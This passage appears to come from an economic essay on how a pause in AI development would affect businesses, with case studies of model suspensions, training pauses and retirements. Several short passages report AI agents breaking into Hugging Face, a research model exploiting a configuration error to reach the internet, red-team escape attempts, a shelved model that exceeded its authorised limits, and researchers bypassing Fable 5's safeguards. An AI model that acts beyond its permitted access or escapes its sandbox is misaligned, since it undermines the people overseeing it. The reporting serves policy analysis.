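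A business can usually fix such problems with ordinary code, which no proposal would prevent. If a new accounting system expects dates in a different format from the one the model writes, a few lines of code can convert them. But code can't help when a new tool requires an ability the model never had. If the accounting system replaced its text records with live video calls, a model that only reads text couldn't use it. Post-training might teach a model to use an unfamiliar program, but adding a major new ability would probably take more computation than MIRI's cap allows.

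### Better results from the same model

Businesses could also get more out of frozen models than they do now. Better prompts helped Tursio, though not Verint, and Cherny thinks extra software can extend a model's abilities somewhat. Tools can also add abilities. A model that makes mistakes in long sums can use a calculator, and one that writes faulty code can run it and read the error messages.

The campaign group PauseAI warns that some "runtime innovations" could drastically change what people can do with existing models, and suggests limiting the publication of such innovations. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms for inference as well as for training. They worry that a discovery in either area could produce dangerous capabilities without a large training run.

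The draft would still encourage research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. The retailer could improve its email sorter, and an insurer could build software that checks a model's work on claims. But a general method that made every model much better at reasoning might be illegal. Long pauses of this kind would allow many small improvements but are meant to prevent the large ones that would be worth most to businesses.

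### Price cuts that need no new model

A provider can make the same model cheaper to run. For example, the retailer sends 900 tokens of instructions with every 100-token email. If the provider stores its processing of the instructions and charges a tenth of the usual rate to reuse it, the retailer pays the equivalent of 190 tokens per email instead of 1,000, a saving of 81%. This saving comes from how the provider runs the model, so it could continue during a pause.

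Customers can also save money by moving easy work to a cheaper model that already exists. A company that sends a billion tokens a month to Claude Fable 5, at $20 per million, pays $20,000. If it moves 80% of them to one of the popular cheap models on OpenRouter, at about $0.50 per million, it pays $4,400. Switching makes sense only for work that the cheaper model can do well.

Companies can make this kind of saving only once, whereas progress in training has cut prices repeatedly. The price of GPT-4's level of performance fell a thousandfold in about two years. If better chips and more efficient software had halved the cost of running any given model each year, they would explain a factor of four, and new models and lower profit margins would explain the remaining factor of 250. The true split is unknown, but a pause that stopped all new models, including small ones, would probably end most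 of the price cuts that customers have come to expect.

Better chips would continue to reduce the price of using models under the open letter's terms. Scher and colleagues would restrict the design of more efficient AI chips and could limit yearly production, though they would allow factories to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. If demand for inference grew faster than the supply of chips, prices might rise. Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange data or how precisely they calculate, to make secret training harder. Large models usually run on many chips at once, so these limits could make them slower and more expensive to use.

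The hardwired pause would instead encourage new inference chips. Mint points out that some companies already make chips with one model's weights built in, but few customers want them because models change so often. Suppose a provider spends $60 million developing such a chip during the year after a model's release, and the chip then saves $5 million a month. If the provider retires the model 14 months after its release, the chip saves $10 million in its two months of use, and the provider loses $50 million. If the model stays in service for ten years, the chip saves $540 million.

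The drawback of this saving is that nobody can post-train a model whose weights are part of the chip. Businesses would have to rely on retrieval and filters to keep it useful, perhaps for a decade.

### Why old models might last longer

During a pause, customers might be able to keep their models longer than they do now. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it has to retire older models to make room for new ones, because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with their number.

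Anthropic's list of models supports this only partly. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was running ten models on its API. By early December it had retired eight of them and released 16 others, so it was running 18. Its costs may have grown less than the number of models, because the list includes three pairs of Fable and Mythos models with matching numbers and dates, and each pair could share most of its costs. Anthropic therefore had room for more models, but its costs would have grown faster if it had kept all 26. If it had released nothing in 2026, it could have kept the original ten without running more models than before.

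Anthropic has already made one exception to retirement. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but paying users of its app can still choose the model and developers can request access through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for this exception partly because many users were fond of it.

Several other things could still force retirements during a pause:

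- **New versions of old models.** If a pause allowed post-training, Anthropic might continue to release updated models and retire the versions they replaced.
- **Growing demand.** A provider short of chips could earn more by giving a rarely used model's capacity to a popular one. This would be more likely if a treaty limited chip production.
- **Safety.** A provider might withdraw an old model if someone discovered a dangerous use for it years after its release.
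- **Inspections.** Under MIRI's draft, owners would have to turn off chips if inspectors couldn't confirm that nobody was using them for banned training.
- **Money.** A provider that lost its investors might close services that didn't pay for themselves.

A pause would remove one common reason for retiring models, but it would not guarantee that any particular model stayed available. A company that needs that guarantee would have to get it in a contract or run an open-weight model.

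### Six months, two years and ten years

A firm that is using an older model when a pause begins can still upgrade to better models that have already been released. If a pause had begun in late November 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 14 months old and about to be retired, a firm still using it could have moved to Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 5.5, or to one of Anthropic's larger models.

We can compare this late firm with an early firm that already uses the newest model. Suppose that without a pause, a new model would come out every two months, and each would be worth $2,000 a month more to either firm than the one before. The late firm upgrades every 14 months and spends $60,000 each time, while the early firm adopts every release at almost no cost. The pause starts just after a release, when the late firm is due to upgrade.

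The late firm moves to the newest model on the first day, as it would have done anyway. It doesn't plan to upgrade again for 14 months, so a six-month pause costs it nothing. In a two-year pause, it goes without one upgrade, worth $14,000 a month, for the last ten months. It loses $140,000 but saves the $60,000 cost of migrating. The early firm starts to lose money after two months, when the first missing model would have arrived. The table shows each firm's loss compared with no pause.

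| Length of pause | Firm on a 14-month-old model | Firm on the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | $0 | $12,000 |
| Two years | $80,000 | $264,000 |
| Ten years | $5.9 million | $7.1 million |

The backlog protects the late firm almost completely at first, but makes little difference over ten years, because by then both firms would be missing nearly all the same progress. The losses also grow much faster than the length of the pause, because each missing model would have built on the one before. For the early firm, a ten-year pause causes about 27 times the loss of a two-year pause.

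These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every new model is worth the same extra amount. An email sorter that makes almost no mistakes can't keep improving for ten years. If the late firm had nothing more to gain after another two years of progress, the ten-year pause would cost it about $2.3 million instead of $5.9 million. For a company like StackBlitz, whose product needed one particular improvement, the loss could be close to zero until the month when the right model would have arrived, and very large after that.

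The calculation also leaves out the work needed to keep ageing models useful. After six months, both firms would be using models about as old as those many businesses use now, so they would need little extra retrieval or filtering. After two years, they would be roughly where Verint was before it stopped using Claude 3 Haiku. After ten years, they would need the full set of repairs, and the proposals differ most on whether those repairs would be legal. A ten-year pause would be much less of a burden if it allowed post-training and new small models than if it allowed only retrieval.

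A pause would take time to affect customers, and its effects would continue after it ended. In the first months, developers could still release models that had already finished pre-training, if the rules allowed post-training and release. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance estimate that, if Anthropic's delay continued beyond January, the effects might appear in the second half of 2027. After a pause, developers would need months to train the next model. The late firm might therefore miss no upgrades during a six-month pause, but its next upgrade might be a smaller improvement than it would have been without the pause.

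## What happened when new models were delayed or withdrawn

No government has imposed even a six-month pause, so the nearest evidence on how customers would respond comes from shorter interruptions at single companies. They varied in what they took away from customers:

| Interruption | Dates | What stopped | What customers could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A few days in August 2025 | An established model in the app | GPT-5 in the app, GPT-4o through the API |
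| Second removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | From February 13, 2026 | The same model in the app | Newer models in the app, dated GPT-4o versions through the API |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | A three-day-old model | Anthropic's older models |
| OpenAI's first training pause | August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | The models OpenAI already sold |
| OpenAI's second training pause | September 20 to October 1, 2026 | Some training and internal use of its frontier models | The models OpenAI already sold |
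| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported September 28, 2026 | A release planned for October | GPT-6 Astra |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to selected security teams. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available. Willison (2026) ran a script to see when the API would stop responding, and lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model.

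Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and later on other companies' clouds.

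For most customers, Opus 4.8 was an obvious fallback. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, switched all its customers' Fable 5 agents to Opus 4.8 and claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that they had no downtime. This is the vendor's own account, but it's plausible because those agents had run on Fable 5 for three days at most.

In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), the consultancy Gartner advised companies to decide which approved model could take over each piece of work, and to pause work that couldn't tolerate lower quality. Employees might have to take back work whose value had come from Fable 5's extra ability. If the insurer had been waiting for Fable 5, its staff would have had to handle the difficult claims themselves again until July.

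Gartner also thought the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A business can't build much on a model in that time, so the suspension provides very little evidence about service dependence. For most customers, it was more like a new model arriving about three weeks late. An order to switch off Opus 4.8 would have been a much harder test, because companies had already built products on it.

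### Usage and revenue during the suspension

OpenRouter's data give a rough idea of where the work went. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), a commentator's analysis, reports the total number of input tokens each week and each developer's share. Multiplying the two gives Anthropic's volume:

| Week in June 2026 | All developers | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before the release) | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion |
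| 9–15 (release and suspension) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion |

The analysis concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points of the market, mainly to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released on June 16 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7% in two weeks. (It can't really have started at zero, because the same analysis counts about 63 billion tokens a day for the previous version, GLM-5.1, or nearly 2% of the total.)

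But the suspension may have had little to do with this. A good model at a tenth of the price would have attracted customers anyway. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 points over the same period, more than Anthropic, although no government had withdrawn any of its models. In the last full week of the suspension, Anthropic still handled over a fifth more tokens than in the week before it released Fable 5, as we'd expect if most customers went back to its older models.

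The revenue evidence is more ambiguous. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026), a Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in June, largely because of the limits on Fable 5, and then recovered. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), by Slash, which issues payment cards to businesses, reports a similar pattern among Slash's customers. Anthropic regained the lead over OpenAI in July, which implies that OpenAI was ahead in June. The return of Fable 5 may have helped, but Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 5 around the end of June and Opus 5 on July 24.

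Quarterly revenue growth alone can be a misleading measure of how the suspension affected sales. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the quarter that ended on June 30, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The half-year total implies about $4.7 billion for the quarter before, so revenue rose to roughly two and a half times that amount in the quarter that included the suspension. In the next quarter, when customers could use Fable 5 almost throughout, revenue grew by only 45%, to $16.8 billion. The faster growth in the spring doesn't show that the suspension helped sales, because most of that quarter's revenue came from models that Anthropic had released before June, and the suspension affected fewer than three of the quarter's 13 weeks.

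Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower summer growth mainly to Anthropic's models becoming weaker relative to its rivals' models, though he mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If he's right, some customers' spending depends on which company has the better new model. This effect comes from competition, so it would largely disappear if every developer paused at once.

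### After Fable 5 came back

Businesses were slow to return to Fable 5. More than two months after its release, it still made up only about 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic's models, Hammond reports, citing Ramp. In July, Opus 4.8 had 28%, according to Ramp figures quoted by Willison (2026). The cheaper Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 within weeks. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* takes this as a sign that Fable 5 had reached the upper limit of what businesses would pay for better performance. Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies, so use among ordinary businesses was probably even lower.

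This suggests few businesses had lost much in June. But there are reasons for the low figure besides price. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, which Ramp's chief economist thinks put some off. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 unless the customers switched them back, so some agents may have stayed there by default.

When Fable 5 returned in July, it also had a new safety classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would block harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models, said its debugging score for Fable 5 had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. No independent tester has verified that result, but programmers who found the returned model less useful would have had good reason not to go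 back to it.

People with monthly subscriptions were more eager to keep Fable 5. Anthropic planned to remove it from their plans after July 7 and instead charge $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. After a backlash online, it extended access until July 12, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports. From July 20 it included the model permanently in its Max and Team Premium plans. Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) argues that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made the original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

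Many of these subscribers were individuals, though Team plans are for organisations. Their complaints show that people wanted the best model when it cost them nothing extra. The businesses in Ramp's data paid for each token, and they mostly chose cheaper models.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's two pauses sound more like the policy in question, because they stopped training and left customers' models running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On August 18, the company announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is usually part of post-training. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according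 to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

Hammond reported on August 24 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of July, to more than $40 billion. The growth continued during the pause in training, and people with knowledge of the company credited it to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had finished before the pause and released in July. A pause in training affects sales only once it delays or prevents a release, which could be months later.

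August looks worse for OpenAI by another measure. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 0.34 points that month, to 43.8%, and that OpenAI underperformed. But OpenAI had also underperformed in July, before the announcement, when its share rose by only 0.23 points. Ramp's measure counts companies that pay any amount, so it can stay flat while existing customers spend much more. We can't determine the effect of the pause from either the favorable figure or the unfavorable one.

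The second pause began around September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models and resumed both 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Because internal inference had stopped, OpenAI's researchers lost access to models, but its customers did not. OpenAI also continued to maintain the models it sold, and on September 25 it fixed the fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images.

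During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses, and that Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. Some businesses may therefore have gained slightly from the pause, although OpenAI could have run the same tests without stopping its training.

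Neither newspaper mentions customer complaints, but customers had very little to complain about. OpenAI first disclosed on October 23 that training had resumed, and customers could not have told from the products alone when it stopped or started. Even if the pause delayed the next model by the full 11 days, a company that upgrades once a year would hardly notice.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). For customers, this was the closest of the six cases to a training-only pause. They kept everything they were already using but didn't get an improvement that was nearly ready.

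It was still a mild pause. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old when the news came out, so even the quickest companies had barely finished moving to it. Companies that wanted something newer could try Claude Opus 5.5 or, from October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI also kept developing models. It now offers another model from the same generation, gpt-6.1-terra, and AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

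Companies also can't complain about missing a release they didn't know was coming. Unless OpenAI had told them the date privately, most would have learned of the plan only when they read that OpenAI had dropped it. The people most likely to have lost money are those who build for the next model before it exists, as Cherny recommends. Their products would have come out late or not at all, and the losses wouldn't be visible in OpenAI's revenue for some time.

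### GPT-4o in ChatGPT and in business software

The reaction was much stronger when OpenAI took away a model that people had used for 15 months. It removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in August 2025, on the day it released GPT-5. Some subscribers protested, although GPT-5 cost them nothing extra and OpenAI considered it better. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI later explained that these subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmer style of conversation.

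This is good evidence that some people depend on a particular model, but most of it comes from consumers. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year may miss its tone in a way that a company using it to sort email wouldn't. Employees who used the app at work also had a practical problem, since they might have to rewrite their prompts. We can't tell from the protests how many employees had this problem.

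When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o for good, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted to keep it, since only paying users could choose it. But it suggests most of the demand had faded within six months, or the people who felt strongly were a small minority from the start.

Neither removal affected business software that called a dated version of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February applied only to the app. Four days later, OpenAI also shut down the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, but that alias pointed to the model used in the app. In March, 22% of Datadog's customers still used GPT-4o. Datadog counts organisations and OpenAI was counting people's daily choices, but the difference is so large that the app is clearly a poor guide to how long businesses keep a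 model.

The shutdown of the dated versions in January 2027 will test businesses' service dependence better than anything that has happened in ChatGPT. But customers will have had notice and a choice of replacements, so it will mostly show how much work and money it takes them to switch.

### A more informative test

The order against Fable 5 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality and had to cut off everyone, which left no comparison group. If it had been able to check, US customers would have kept the model while foreign customers lost it. We would then have had much better evidence, because we could have compared how the two groups' spending, output and use of rival models changed over the same three weeks. GLM-5.2 and the other June releases would have confused the results much less, since they would have been available to both groups.

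A provider could run a similar test deliberately, without leaving any customer worse off. Suppose it has 2,000 business customers on a version it plans to retire in a year. It picks 1,000 at random and promises to keep the version running for them for three more years at the same price. The others get the usual retirement notice. If 700 of the customers with the guarantee move to a newer model within the year anyway, most businesses evidently want the improvement. If only 100 do, most migrations happen because providers force them. The provider would need to record migrations separately for each application.

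This would show whether businesses choose to upgrade, but not how much they lose if they can't. To measure that, an employer with 1,000 programmers could give half of them every new model as it comes out and keep the other half on today's models for a year. It would compare how much working code each group finishes, how many faults customers later find in it and how long repairs take. It could also offer programmers in the second group a choice between getting the new models and a bonus of, say, $200 a month. If most took the bonus, the new models would probably be worth less than $200 a month to them.

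The effects of several releases could add up over a year, but not over 18 or 11 days. Programmers who knew the freeze would last a year would also adapt to it, for example by writing better tools around the old model, instead of waiting for the new one to come back. The same trial in customer service would probably give a different answer, so one result wouldn't apply to every kind of work.

Neither experiment would reproduce a pause that applied to every AI developer. In both, rival companies would keep upgrading, putting the employer at a disadvantage it wouldn't face in a general pause. To exclude that effect, the employer would have to measure the programmers' work rather than its sales. Investors and suppliers would also carry on as normal, so the experiments couldn't show whether a provider that had stopped improving its models could still afford to run them.
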